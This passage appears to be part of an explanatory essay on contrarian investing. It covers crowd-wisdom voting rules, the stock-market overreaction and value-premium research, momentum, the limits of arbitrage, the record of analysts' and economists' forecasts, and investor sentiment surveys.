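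The art study also shows how shared knowledge can mislead a panel of professionals. Everyone in the trade knows that expensive works are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that knowledge once per person. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price once about a quarter of the panel voted for it.

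Later tests have given mixed results. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) had 1,152 people rank countries by population, films by box-office takings and paintings by price. A version of the rule beat three standard voting methods at recovering the true order. The rule seems to work less well on answers from AI language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models of differing accuracy choosing between two options, and the rule was right 79.9% of the time, against 85.1% for a majority vote. They explain that the shared biases the rule corrects in people are much weaker in these models.

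Forecasting is harder than trivia because nobody yet knows the answer. Lee, Danileiko and Vi tested the rule on the 256 games of the 2017 American football season, using people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. The rule at first seemed to beat the majority slightly, but they reported in a corrigendum that, after they fixed a coding error, it had got 170 games right, slightly fewer than the majority. In one game, 22% of respondents backed the Cleveland Browns against the Pittsburgh Steelers. The rule picked the Browns because people had expected only 20% to back them, but the Steelers won.

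*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three more tests, on football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections. The rule did worse than a majority vote among students predicting football games. Among people who had shown knowledge of the subject, it did slightly better than a majority vote in all three tests. In the elections, for example, it called 91 of 110 races correctly, against 87.5 for the majority (a tie counts as half). A statistical model from the website FiveThirtyEight beat both in all three tests. On football, a majority vote among media commentators was the most accurate forecast.

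## Does buying the stocks that other investors reject pay?

Monthly prices for US shares go back to 1926, so researchers can calculate what buying unpopular shares would have earned. Unpopular shares have usually beaten popular ones over three to five years, but they have tended to keep falling behind for the first few months. From 2007 to 2020, cheap shares did worse than expensive ones.

### Overreaction

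Suppose a share costs $50 and the company then loses a large customer. The news justifies a price of $40, but alarmed investors sell until the share costs $30. If the company's profits later turn out better than investors feared and the price climbs to $40, someone who bought at $30 earns a 33% return. She agreed with everyone else that the news was bad, but bet that the price had fallen too far.

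*Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (De Bondt and Thaler, 1985) draws on psychology experiments showing that people who revise an estimate tend to give too much weight to recent information and too little to prior information. If investors do the same, share prices that have moved a long way should later move back, and the largest moves should reverse the most.

A buyer at $30 might also do well because the share is risky. If the company is now close to bankruptcy, people will hold its shares only if they expect a high return. In that case $30 was the right price, and the extra return is compensation for the risk. Unpopular shares would do well on average under either explanation, so a high average return isn't enough to tell which is right.

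### The 35 losers and the 35 winners

Every third December from 1932 to 1977, De Bondt and Thaler ranked shares on the New York Stock Exchange by how far each had beaten or trailed the market over the previous three years. They put the top 35 in a "winner" portfolio and the bottom 35 in a "loser" portfolio, then followed both for the next three years, which gave them 16 separate tests. Between 347 and 1,089 companies qualified each time. Most were large and well established because each needed at least 85 months of price data.

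On average, the losers went on to beat the market by 19.6%, and the winners trailed it by 5.0%, a gap of 24.6 percentage points. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The losers accounted for four fifths of the gap, so buying unpopular shares paid much better than betting against popular ones.

The gain also came slowly. After 12 months the gap was only 5.4%, which could easily be due to chance, and most of the rest came in the second and third years. De Bondt and Thaler found no reversal when they ranked shares on a single year's returns.

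### Risk, company size and January

De Bondt and Thaler believed the losers were safer than the winners. They measured risk by beta, how much a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Over the five years before the ranking, the losers' average beta was 1.03 and the winners' was 1.37.

The economist K. C. Chan objected in 1988 that a share's risk changes when its price collapses. If a company has assets worth $100 million and debts of $50 million, its shareholders' stake is worth $50 million, and a 10% change in asset value changes that stake by 20%. If the assets fall to $60 million, the stake falls to $10 million, and a further 10% change in asset value changes it by 60%. Clements, Drew and colleagues repeated Chan's test on data from 1926 to 2003 in *The Death of the Overreaction Anomaly?*. After the ranking date, the losers' beta rose by about 0.4 and the winners' fell by about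 0.5. Once they allowed for this, neither portfolio's return differed significantly from what its risk would predict.

Clements and colleagues also ran the original test on the two decades after De Bondt and Thaler's data ended. The pattern was stronger in the new data, although patterns found by searching old data often vanish when tested on new data. From 1983 to 2003, the losers beat the market by 53.7% over 36 months, while the winners trailed it by 4.0%.

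Clements and colleagues then adjusted the returns with Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's 1993 model, which explains a portfolio's return by its exposure to the whole market, to small companies and to companies whose shares are cheap relative to their book value. The losers behaved like small, cheap companies, which have historically earned higher returns than others. After the adjustment, the losers' unexplained return was about 0.2% a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that contrarian investors were being paid for taking risk.

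That conclusion assumes that small and cheap companies earn more because they are riskier. If cheap shares earn more because investors overreact to bad news, the adjustment removes the effect De Bondt and Thaler were looking for. Still, the retest shows that buying past losers is largely the same bet as buying small, cheap companies, so an investor who already owns such companies gains little by adding past losers.

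The timing of the gains is harder to explain. About 90% of the losers' advantage came in the three Januaries of the test period, when they beat the market by 8.1%, 5.6% and 4.0%. A common explanation is that US investors sell losing shares late in the year to claim the loss for tax, and prices recover in January. De Bondt and Thaler had no explanation of their own, but they doubted that tax selling fully explained the gains, because the losers jumped again in later Januaries and rose by more than they had fallen at the end of the year.

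Adding up monthly returns, as both papers do, can also exaggerate the profit on very low-priced shares. If a share's recorded price alternates between $1.00 and $1.25 because some trades happen at the buyer's price and others at the seller's, it gains 25% one month and loses 20% the next. These returns add up to a 5% gain every two months, even though the price ends where it started. According to Clements and colleagues, De Bondt and two co-authors conceded in 1999 that the profits might be illusory for reasons like this.

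### The value premium

Most contrarian investors today choose shares by their price relative to the company's accounts instead of by past losses. A common measure is book value, which is what a company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts. A company with a book value of $80 million and a stock-market value of $100 million is a "value" share. One with the same book value and a market value of $1 billion is a "growth" share, because its buyers are paying for profits they expect later. The value premium is the return on value shares minus the return on growth shares.

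Dartmouth's *Description of Fama/French Factors* sets out the standard way to measure the return from buying rejected stocks. French sorts US shares by company size and by the ratio of book to market value. Each month he subtracts the average return of the small and large growth portfolios from the average return of the small and large value portfolios. The result, called HML for "high minus low", is positive when cheap shares return more than expensive ones.

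The value premium has shrunk since Fama and French drew attention to it in 1992. LeCompte's *The Post-publication Value Premium* summarises a 2020 paper in which Fama and French compared value shares with the market as a whole. The average advantage fell from 0.42% a month (about 5% a year) in 1963–1991 to 0.11% a month (a little over 1% a year) in 1992–2019. Investors may have read the research and bid up the prices of value shares. But monthly returns vary so much that Fama and French could not rule out that the underlying premium was unchanged and the later results were bad luck.

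### The long loss from 2007 to 2020

An investor who bought value shares and bet against growth shares at the start of 2007 had lost 55% by the middle of 2020, or nearly 6% a year. *Reports of Value's Death May Be Greatly Exaggerated* (Arnott, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the strategy had stopped working.

The difference between the returns on value and growth shares has three parts. The first comes from shares that change groups. Some value shares recover and stop being cheap, while some growth shares disappoint and stop being expensive, and both changes help the value investor. The second is the difference in profitability between value and growth companies. The third is the change in what investors will pay for the same profits. Suppose value shares cost 10 times annual profits and growth shares 20 times. If investors decide to pay 40 times profits for growth shares, growth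 investors double their money and value investors fall behind, even if no company's profits have changed.

An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract The Evidence-Based Investor reprints, found no significant difference in the first two parts before and after 2007. The third accounts for the entire loss. At the start of 2007 value shares were in the most expensive quarter of their historical range relative to growth shares, and by June 2020 they were in the cheapest 1%. LeCompte reports in *Value Investing Not Dead?* that the widening valuation gap between the two cost value investors 7.2% a year after 2007, compared with 0.7% a year before. Without the widening after 2007, value would have beaten growth by a little over 1% a year.

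Arnott and colleagues also blame the way the value strategy identifies cheap stocks. Book value mostly leaves out what a company has built up through research, software and brands, so a company rich in such assets can look more expensive than it is. The strategy did much better when they added estimates of these assets to book value.

Arnott and colleagues built many alternative histories by drawing at random from past returns, and found that a fall this deep had a 2.3% probability. That is too unlikely to ignore, but it doesn't prove that the premium has gone. Even after the fall, someone who had held value shares since July 1963 was 4.3 times as rich as someone who had held growth shares.

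Separating the effect of price gaps from underlying returns supports holding on to value shares only if the gap in 2020 was a mistake. Investors might have been right to pay more for growth companies whose profits were about to surge. The gap could then close as those profits rose, without value shares recovering.

### What has happened since 2020

Swedroe (2026), in *Valuation Spreads Continue to Favor Value Stocks*, reports a strong recovery in value stocks. From October 2020 to August 2026, a US value index from the fund company Dimensional returned 17.9% a year, 4.9 percentage points more than the US market. A dollar in the index grew to about $2.65, compared with $2.06 in the market. Outside the US, value stocks beat the market by 7.9 percentage points a year. The period begins near the low point for value stocks, so these figures make the strategy look better than it is.

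Someone who had held on since the start of 2007 was still far behind in August 2024. The strategy had fallen 55% by mid-2020, so it needed a gain of 122% to break even. It gained only about 36% from July 2020 to August 2024, according to the monthly returns in YCharts' *Fama-French Monthly HML Benchmark Return*, which uses a slightly different version of French's measure. If the strategy stood at 100 at the start of 2007, it was at 45 in mid-2020 and about 61 in August 2024.

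Whether value stocks did well in 2025 depends on how value is defined. LSEG's *US Russell Quarterly Spotlight Q4 2025* shows that growth stocks beat value stocks among large US companies that year. But Morningstar's *Amid a Messy US Value Stock Comeback, Investors Shouldn't Turn Away* reports that one of the research firm's value indexes did well, partly because it included Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose shares rose more than 60%.

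In 2026 value stocks pulled far ahead of growth stocks as investors sold AI shares. According to the Chinese market report *从追逐AI到拥抱防御* ("From chasing AI to embracing defence") (赵, 2026), the Russell 1000 Value index had risen 25% by mid-November while the Russell 1000 Growth index had fallen 1.8%, which put value on course for its best year relative to growth on record. Even if the HML strategy had gained the full difference of about 27% on its August 2024 level, it would stand at only about 78, well below its 2007 level.

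Part of the 2026 gain reverses the widening that Arnott and colleagues described. Barclays analysts quoted in the Chinese report say that household-goods and food companies, one of the sectors driving the rally, have led because investors are paying more for the same profits, not because profits are growing faster. Such gains can't continue forever. According to Swedroe, though, the price gap between US value and growth shares was still wider in September 2026 than it had been about 80% of the time. He considers this gap the best predictor of the value premium over about ten years, but says it predicts little in the short term. The Capital Spectator's *Value and Small Caps Stage a Comeback. Will It Last This Time?* (2026) points out that several rebounds in the past two decades soon faded.

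### Momentum

Over shorter periods, investors have done better by following the crowd. In 1993 the economists Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman tested a strategy of buying the US shares that had performed best over the previous three to twelve months and betting against those that had performed worst. Holding the positions for another three to twelve months was profitable on average. One version, which used six months of past returns and held the positions for six months, earned about 12% a year between 1965 and 1989. Economists use the word "momentum" for this tendency of recent winners to keep winning.

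Part of the first year's profit disappeared over the following two years, which fits the slow reversal that De Bondt and Thaler found. One common explanation is that investors react too slowly to news at first, so prices drift in the direction of the news for some months. Others then buy because the price has been rising, and push it too far.

Kenneth French's *Data Library* at Dartmouth has separate series for short-term reversal, momentum and long-term reversal. The short-term reversal series tracks a bet that the shares with the lowest returns over the last month will recover. The momentum series tracks a bet on the shares with the highest returns over the eleven months before that. The long-term reversal series tracks a bet on the shares with the lowest returns between five years ago and one year ago.

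The same unpopular share can be a bad purchase for the next six months and a good one for the next three years. Someone who buys whatever fell most last year is betting against momentum. French's long-term measure avoids this by ignoring the most recent year and identifying losers by their earlier falls.

### Right in the end and ruined first

If disliked shares are too cheap, other investors should buy them until their prices rise to fair value. De Bondt and Thaler asked why this doesn't happen and left the question open. Much of the answer is that betting that a mispriced share will correct is risky even for an investor who is right, because the price can move further from fair value first.

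An investor with $100 might buy $200 of cheap shares and sell short $200 of expensive ones, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Her broker requires her own money to stay at or above a quarter of the value of the shares she has sold short. If the cheap shares then fall 10% and the expensive ones rise 20%, she loses $60. Her remaining $40 can support a short position of only $160, but hers has grown to $240, so the broker makes her close a third of both positions.

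Now suppose all prices return to where they began. She makes $40 on the two thirds of her position that she still has, which leaves her with $80. She was right that the gap would close, but she has still lost a fifth of her money. If the expensive shares had first risen 40% instead of 20%, she would have lost everything before they fell back.

Moves of this size have happened before. According to Swedroe's figures, a Dimensional fund that buys small US value companies lost 9.0% a year from 2018 to September 2020, while the S&P 500 index of large companies gained 10.8% a year. Over that period, $100 would have become about $77 in the fund and $133 in the index. Part of the gap came from company size, because small stocks in general also did badly.

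Borrowing also costs money for as long as the bet lasts. Short sellers pay a fee to the owners of the shares they borrow, and the owners can usually ask for them back at any time. Value shares beat the market by a little over 1% a year from 1992 to 2019, so a contrarian who paid 2% a year in interest to buy them would have lost the whole advantage.

In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described a further problem for professional investors. A fund manager's clients can't easily tell whether a loss comes from bad judgement or from a good bet that hasn't paid off yet, and many take their money out after a loss. The manager must then sell cheap shares just when they have become cheaper, which pushes their prices down further. Managers who foresee this will make smaller bets against the crowd, so the mispricing lasts longer.

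In the late 1990s Julian Robertson, who ran the hedge fund company Tiger Management, refused to pay the prices other investors were paying for technology shares. His funds lost money while those shares soared, and clients withdrew billions of dollars. In March 2000, the month the technology boom peaked, he announced that he was closing the funds. Value shares then beat growth shares for most of the next seven years.

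An investor who uses only her own money and doesn't borrow avoids forced sales and departing clients, but she may have to wait a long time. Anyone who bought US value shares in 2007 had to accept more than 13 years of underperformance without knowing whether the shares would recover.

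## Does betting against analysts and economists pay?

Stock analysts publish their opinions, whereas a contrarian who buys cheap shares has to infer other investors' opinions from prices. Most analysts work for banks or brokers, and they issue earnings forecasts, a share price target for a year ahead and a recommendation such as "buy" or "hold" for each company they follow. IBES, a commercial database, has earnings forecasts going back to 1976, so researchers can check what an investor would have earned by betting against the analysts.

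### Long-term growth forecasts

Analysts also forecast the annual growth in a company's earnings per share over the next three to five years. La Porta (1996), in *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, showed that betting against these forecasts earned unusually high returns, because the forecasts were too extreme. From 1982 to 1991, shares with the lowest growth forecasts beat shares with the highest by about 20 percentage points a year.

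Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and colleagues repeated the test over a longer period in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019). Each December from 1981 to 2015, they ranked US companies by analysts' average forecast of earnings growth and split them into ten groups of about 236. Analysts expected earnings to grow 4% a year in the bottom group and 38% in the top group. Over the next year, shares in the bottom group returned 15% on average, while those in the top group returned 3%. The top group's shares were also riskier by the usual measure, with an average beta of 1.51 against 0.79, so compensation for market risk can't explain the gap.

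Nearly all of the gap came from the favoured shares doing badly. The *Internet Appendix for "Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns"* gives returns separately for large companies. The tenth that analysts were gloomiest about returned 12.6% a year, the next six groups between 11.8% and 13.9%, and the tenth they were most optimistic about 3.1%. Buying the large companies that analysts disliked would have done no better than buying from the middle of the list. The profit came from avoiding or betting against the companies they liked most. De Bondt and Thaler had found the reverse when they sorted shares by past returns, with the unpopular shares supplying most of the gain.

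### The kernel of truth

Analysts had good reasons for their favourites. Over the three years before the ranking, earnings per share at companies in the rosiest tenth grew by 56% on average, while earnings in the gloomiest tenth fell by 8%. Some of that success continued. Over the next five years the favoured companies' earnings grew 11% a year, compared with 8% for other companies. But analysts had forecast 39%. (These figures leave out companies that were losing money at the start or the end of the five years.)

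Bordalo and colleagues call this a "kernel of truth" because people react to news in the right direction but too strongly. Companies that go on to grow as Google did are rare, but they are more common among recent fast growers. A run of good results brings such companies to mind, so analysts overestimate the chance of having found another. A doctor can make the same mistake by overestimating the chance that a patient who tests positive for a rare disease has it. The positive test makes the disease more likely, but the patient is probably still healthy.

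To measure the overreaction, the team assumed that part of any earnings surprise lasts and part is a one-off. A forecaster who weighed the news correctly would change their estimate of a company's underlying earning power by

revision = *K* × surprise

where *K* depends on how much of a typical surprise lasts. Analysts behave as if the formula were

revision = *K* × (1 + *θ*) × surprise

and *θ* measures how much they overreact. The best fit was a *K* of about 0.76 and a *θ* of 0.9. So if earnings come in 10% above expectations, the correct revision is about 7.6%, and analysts make one of about 14.4%. The team estimated these numbers from earnings and forecasts alone, without using share prices, and the model still produced a return gap of 8.6 points between the gloomiest and rosiest groups. The actual gap was 12.

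The model does less well for the companies that analysts disliked. It predicts that analysts' forecasts for them would be too low, but those forecasts were also too high.

Someone who reversed the growth forecasts would therefore have been wrong about earnings in both groups. The favoured companies grew faster, and the disliked ones fell short of even their modest forecasts. The right response was to discount the 39% heavily. A bet against the favoured shares paid because their prices reflected much of the same optimism. In the years before the ranking, these shares tended to beat the market on the days around earnings announcements. In the year after it, they tended to lag on those days, as investors found out that growth had slowed.

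The correction also depends on the forecast horizon. For every ten percentage points that analysts had raised a long-term growth forecast over the previous three years, growth over the next four years fell about 2.8 points further short of the forecast. For earnings only one or two years ahead, there is some evidence that analysts react too little, so a contrarian who assumed that they overreact would have corrected those forecasts in the wrong direction.

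Other researchers doubt that analysts' forecasts contain much truth. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, by Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, found that long-term earnings growth persists no more than chance would produce, and that analysts' growth forecasts add little predictive power. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, by Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), is mainly about startup investors, but it found that analysts' record in predicting earnings also looks much like a random benchmark. If these findings are right, the forecasts have a likelihood ratio near 1, and an outsider should ignore them.

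### Is it a separate source of profit?

Nearly a third of the companies in the tenth that analysts were most optimistic about were losing money, compared with 12% in the tenth they were least optimistic about. Unprofitable companies tend to have low returns whatever analysts think of them, so a bet against analysts may just be a bet on profitable companies.

The appendix tests this by adjusting for known patterns in returns. Buying the tenth of shares that analysts were gloomiest about and selling short the tenth they were rosiest about earned 1.16% a month after adjusting for market risk. Adjusting for company size and the value premium as well cut this to 0.55%, and adding profitability and how much companies invest cut it to 0.03%, which is indistinguishable from zero. An investor who already favoured cheap, profitable companies that invest cautiously would have gained almost nothing by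 also betting against analysts. Weighting each share by the company's market value also shrank the gap in returns between the two groups, to 6.4 percentage points a year, which could be due to chance.

As with De Bondt and Thaler's losers, such adjustments may remove the effect the test is meant to detect. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Finance without exotic risk*, offer evidence that they do. They calculated what each share would have cost if investors had believed the analysts and required the same return from every company. These hypothetical prices change only when forecasts change or earnings differ from forecasts, yet their movements accounted for most of the value premium and most of the extra return on small companies between 1981 and 2022.

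The argument is weaker for profitability. Companies with low profits often lose money and drop out of the data, and Bordalo and colleagues say that, as a result, they could not fully explain the return on profitable companies. Profitability is one of the controls that make the gap disappear, so it is unclear whether analysts' growth forecasts offer investors a separate source of profit.

### Analysts against 125 predictors

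Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff (2019), in *Analysts and Anomalies*, compared analysts with 125 variables that published research had linked to future returns, such as past returns, share issues and price relative to book value. Each month they counted how many variables marked a share as a buy and how many as a sell. They also calculated analysts' expected return by comparing the median price target with the current price.

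| | Return implied by analysts' targets | Actual return over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth of shares with the most "sell" signals | 45% | 9% |
| Fifth of shares with the most "buy" signals | 33% | 16% |

The price targets, which cover 1999 to 2017, were far too high for both groups and implied higher returns for shares with sell signals than for shares with buy signals. Very low-priced shares inflate the average targets, but the main results hold when those shares are excluded. Recommendations hardly differed between the groups, averaging 3.74 for shares with sell signals and 3.75 for shares with buy signals on a scale from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy").

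One suspected cause is that fast-growing companies are potential clients for the analysts' banks. Yet the pattern also appeared among companies that did no investment-banking business in the year before or after, and among the "All-Star" analysts chosen by the magazine *Institutional Investor*.

*Security Analysts and Capital Market Anomalies* (Guo, Li and Wei, 2018) found that analysts tended to give better recommendations to shares that were overvalued according to the predictors, and that these shares later did particularly badly. Analysts whose recommendations agreed more with the predictors were more skilled.

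An investor who uses such predictors against analysts is practising independent dissent, because a company's accounts and past returns are evidence about the company itself. She also has some reason to expect analysts to move towards her view, since Engelberg and colleagues found that the predictors forecast changes in price targets and recommendations up to a year ahead. Analysts' targets conflicted with the predictors less in later years, but some conflict remained.

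### What analysts get right

When analysts change a recommendation or a price target, the share price tends to move in the same direction, and Engelberg and colleagues cite several studies showing that it keeps drifting that way afterwards. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) used an AI language model to turn the text of analysts' reports into numbers, and found that these also helped to predict returns over the next 12 months, even after allowing for changes in the analysts' forecasts. The reports were most useful for large, mature companies and when skilled, experienced analysts wrote them.

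Analysts' price targets work better when they are used to rank shares. LeCompte's *Use Analyst Target Price Forecasts to Rank Stocks?* summarises a 2023 paper by Adam Farago, Erik Hjalmarsson and Ming Zeng, who compared each analyst's targets only with that analyst's other targets, so that optimistic analysts had no more influence than cautious ones. From 1999 to 2021, the shares that analysts ranked highest beat those they ranked lowest by 0.96% a month before trading costs, or 0.57% with shares weighted by company size. An investor could have made money by following these rankings, even though the same analysts' raw targets predicted returns in the wrong direction.

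Palley, Steffen and Zhang (2025), in *The Effect of Dispersion on the Informativeness of Consensus Analyst Target Prices*, found that analysts' consensus predicts returns in the wrong direction when their price targets for a share are far apart. A higher average target then goes with much lower returns, whereas it goes with higher returns when the targets are close together.

Their explanation is that some analysts are slow to cut their targets after bad news. Suppose a share costs $50 and ten analysts all have a target of $60, which implies a 20% gain. Bad news then takes the price to $35. Six analysts cut their targets to $40 and four do nothing. The average target is now $48, which implies a 37% gain, so the bad news has made the consensus look more optimistic.

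Stale targets meet the condition that the Roman pots illustrated, since the fault appears mostly when the truth is unfavourable. An outsider who knows nothing about the company can also spot the fault, because disagreement among analysts is visible. Palley and colleagues tested a strategy that took shares with high average targets, bought those on which analysts agreed most and sold short those on which they agreed least. It earned over 11% a year. The reversal occurred mainly in shares popular with small investors, who can look up average targets free online and may take them at face value.

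### Using the errors in advance

Large forecast errors are easy to find in hindsight, but an investor has to predict them. In *Analyst Bias and Mispricing*, Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov (2023) estimated how far each US company's consensus earnings forecast was likely to miss, every month from 1986 to 2016. They used only facts known at the time, such as the previous year's miss, the company's credit rating and its recent returns.

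The predicted errors forecast returns, but only for companies that are hard to value. Among the fifth that are hardest to value, shares with the least optimistic forecasts beat those with the most optimistic by 1.1% to 1.2% a month, after adjusting for company size, cheapness, profitability and investment. The same adjustments had eliminated the gap in returns between companies with the lowest and highest growth forecasts. The researchers think investors rely on analysts most when they have little other information.

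An investor using this method would sometimes have bet against pessimism, buying a share when analysts' forecasts were predicted to be too low, even if other predictors marked it as a sell. The method corrects for a known directional bias and requires years of data on each type of company.

Betting against analysts' growth forecasts seems to have stayed profitable after La Porta's paper was published in 1996. The tenth of stocks with the lowest forecasts beat the tenth with the highest by about 14 percentage points a year for portfolios formed up to 1997, and by about 12 points for those formed from 1998 to 2015. These averages are unstable, because moving just the portfolio formed in December 1998 into the earlier period changes them to 9 and 16.

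Stock-picking strategies in general have weakened. LeCompte, in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, reports a 2024 study of 204 strategies that linked 61% of the decline to cheaper and easier trading, especially the switch to quoting US share prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, and less of it to publication of the strategies. Bordalo and colleagues' newer data end in 2022, before the AI share boom, when many investors again paid high prices for expected growth.

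### The recession that economists expected in 2023

In 2022 the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation, and most economists expected a recession. A Bloomberg survey of 38 economists that December put the chance at 70% (Fox Business, *Is the US economy headed for a recession in 2023?*, 2022). Cowen (2023), in *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession*, mentions a poll in which 85% of economists predicted one.

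The recession never came. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) forecast growth of 0.7% in 2023, and its *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) put it at 2.4%.

Some people had bet against the recession forecast partly because it was so popular. In *Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever* (2022), the economist Ed Yardeni's newsletter, Yardeni QuickTakes, cited "contrarian instincts" as a reason to be more confident in a milder slowdown.

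The newsletter was right to doubt the recession but wrong about the slowdown, since growth sped up in 2023, as *Economists Predicted a Recession. So Far They’ve Been Wrong* (2024) reports. Even a fully correct call would be only weak evidence for the method. Suppose economists put the chance of a recession at 70%. If they are well calibrated, there will be no recession 30% of the time. If events to which they give a 70% chance happen only 40% of the time, there will be no recession 60% of the time. One miss is only twice as likely under the second assumption, so someone who started at even odds between the two should move to about 67% for the second. Even a 40% chance of recession would have been high for a single year.

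Economists' more common mistake is to miss recessions. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied 153 recessions in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and found that private economists' consensus had predicted only five of them by April of the year before. Despite this strong bias toward predicting growth, someone who predicted a recession every time economists predicted growth would have been wrong about nine times in ten, because the countries were in recession in only roughly one year in ten on average.

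A better clue came during 2023, when growth forecasts for the year rose by about two percentage points while the consensus chance of a recession stayed near 65% for most of it (Fortune, 2023). If forecasters used all their information at once, one upward revision would not make another likely. But Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko showed in 2015 that average forecasts move too slowly. When the average inflation forecast rises, inflation tends to exceed even the new forecast. To exploit that error, a bettor would go further in the direction economists are already moving, which is the opposite of a contrarian bet.

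### Interest rates and average forecasts

Economists' forecasts of interest rates have a worse record. In a 2007 study of individual forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, Karlyn Mitchell and Douglas Pearce found that none predicted the direction of changes better than chance. For long-term government bonds, many did significantly worse than they would have by assuming the rate would not change. The sensible response is to assume no change rather than bet on the opposite of the forecasts.

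Some forecasting failures look too large for chance, but they don't reliably show which way the next forecast will be wrong. In April 2014 all 67 economists in a Bloomberg survey expected the yield on ten-year US government bonds to rise over the next six months, and it fell from about 2.7% to about 2.3%. Economists had for years been predicting rises that didn't come, so a reader could have learned to subtract something from their forecasts. In late 2021 most forecasters expected the yield to reach about 2% by the end of 2022, but it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, so subtracting anything from their forecast would have made the error larger.

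Individual dissenters do not usually improve on the average. Victor Zarnowitz found in 1984 that the average forecast in the survey the Philadelphia Fed now runs was more accurate over time than most of the individual forecasters. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 1%, 2% and 6%, and growth is 2%. Their squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, an average of 5.7. The average forecast is 3%, with a squared error of only 1. The difference between 5.7 and 1 is the variance of the forecasts. This relationship always holds, so the average forecast can never have a larger squared error than the forecasters have on average. One economist in the example beat the average forecast, but a reader would have needed to know beforehand which one. Averaging also does not remove an error that everyone shares, as in April 2014.

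Prediction markets offer another way to look for exploitable errors, because traders can profit from any they notice. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, compared prices on Kalshi with the median economist forecast in Reuters polls before monthly US inflation releases. If economists failed to learn from their misses, traders should have bet that the next figure would differ from the forecast in the same direction, but they did not. After a surprise, the average forecast implied by Kalshi prices stayed close to the economists' median. The comparison covered 46 releases of overall inflation and 39 of core inflation (which excludes food and energy), so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

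Traders did change the probability they gave to extreme outcomes. When inflation came in 0.1 points above the economists' median, they raised the probability of monthly inflation above 0.3% in the next release by about 4.7 points. Those probabilities helped to predict high inflation even when the market's average forecast was close to the economists' median. A reader who saw only the median would have underestimated the risk of high inflation, but Kalshi's prices already reflected it.

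## Do surveys of investor mood work as contrary indicators?

A sentiment indicator measures how optimistic investors are. Many people treat widespread optimism as a signal to sell and widespread gloom as a signal to buy. The usual argument is that people who expect prices to rise have already bought, so when nearly everyone is optimistic, few buyers remain to push prices higher. If this rule works, the market tends to do the opposite of what investors expect, and betting against them is profitable.

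### Three gauges

The American Association of Individual Investors (AAII), a US non-profit, has polled its members every week since July 1987 on whether they expect the stock market to rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. Each member can vote once a week (LeCompte, *AAII Investor Sentiment as a Stock Market Indicator*). Analysts usually subtract the percentage who expect a fall from the percentage who expect a rise, and the result is called net bullishness here. By 2013, on average, 38.8% had expected a rise and 30.6% a fall, for an average net bullishness of about 8 points (Greenbackd, *Is the AAII Sentiment Survey a Contrarian Indicator*, 2013). The association invites all its roughly 150,000 members to answer but doesn't disclose how many do, Fortune (2025) reports. Rotblut (2010), who edits the association's journal, describes the members as well educated and affluent,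 so they are not a cross-section of the public.

The company Investors Intelligence has tracked the opinions of investment newsletters since 1963. Its editors read more than 120 of them and label each one bullish, bearish or neutral. Only four people labelled them in the first five decades, which kept the labels consistent.

The third gauge is the average share of a portfolio that Wall Street strategists advise their banks' clients to hold in stocks rather than bonds or cash. The broker Merrill Lynch began calculating it in 1985, and Bank of America continued the series after buying Merrill. A rise from 55% to 60% means that the strategists have become more optimistic.

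### Optimism follows rising prices

Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six surveys covering different periods between 1963 and 2011. Besides the AAII poll and the newsletter count, they used Gallup polls of investors, a survey of company finance chiefs, the economist Robert Shiller's survey of wealthy individuals and a University of Michigan survey of consumers. Although these groups have little in common, their answers mostly moved together, with an average correlation of 0.43.

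Respondents were most optimistic after prices had risen. An extra 20% rise over the past year raised the next-year return Gallup's respondents expected by about 1.8 percentage points. Across the surveys, the latest quarter's return affected expectations about ten times as much as the return four quarters earlier. Greenwood and Shleifer's conversion of the Gallup answers gives an expected return of 14.3% in January 2000, two months before the technology boom peaked, and a low of 3.9% in February 2009, a month before US shares began a long recovery.

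Economists estimate future market returns using measures such as dividends. When shares are expensive relative to their dividends, later returns have tended to be low. If investors were rational in the way that standard models assume, their stated expectations would rise and fall with these estimates. Greenwood and Shleifer found the opposite in all six surveys, whose correlations with the ratio of dividends to prices ranged from −0.19 to −0.57.

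Respondents seem to have meant what they said, because investors put more money into stock funds when the surveys were optimistic. Companies may have been selling to these investors, since more companies went public in months when Gallup's respondents were hopeful.

The surveys predicted actual returns much less well, even as contrary indicators. For each extra percentage point of return that Gallup's respondents expected, the market returned about 2 points less over the next 12 months, a link weak enough to be due to chance. Over 36 months it returned about 7.5 points less. That link is less likely to be due to chance, although the Gallup data contain only about five separate three-year periods. The AAII poll had no statistically significant link with returns over either horizon.

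### Trading on the AAII poll

Using data from July 1987 to mid-July 2025, LeCompte compared the poll's net bullishness with the S&P 500's return over the following 26 weeks. The correlation was −0.11. Its square, about 1%, is the share of the variation in returns that the poll accounted for.

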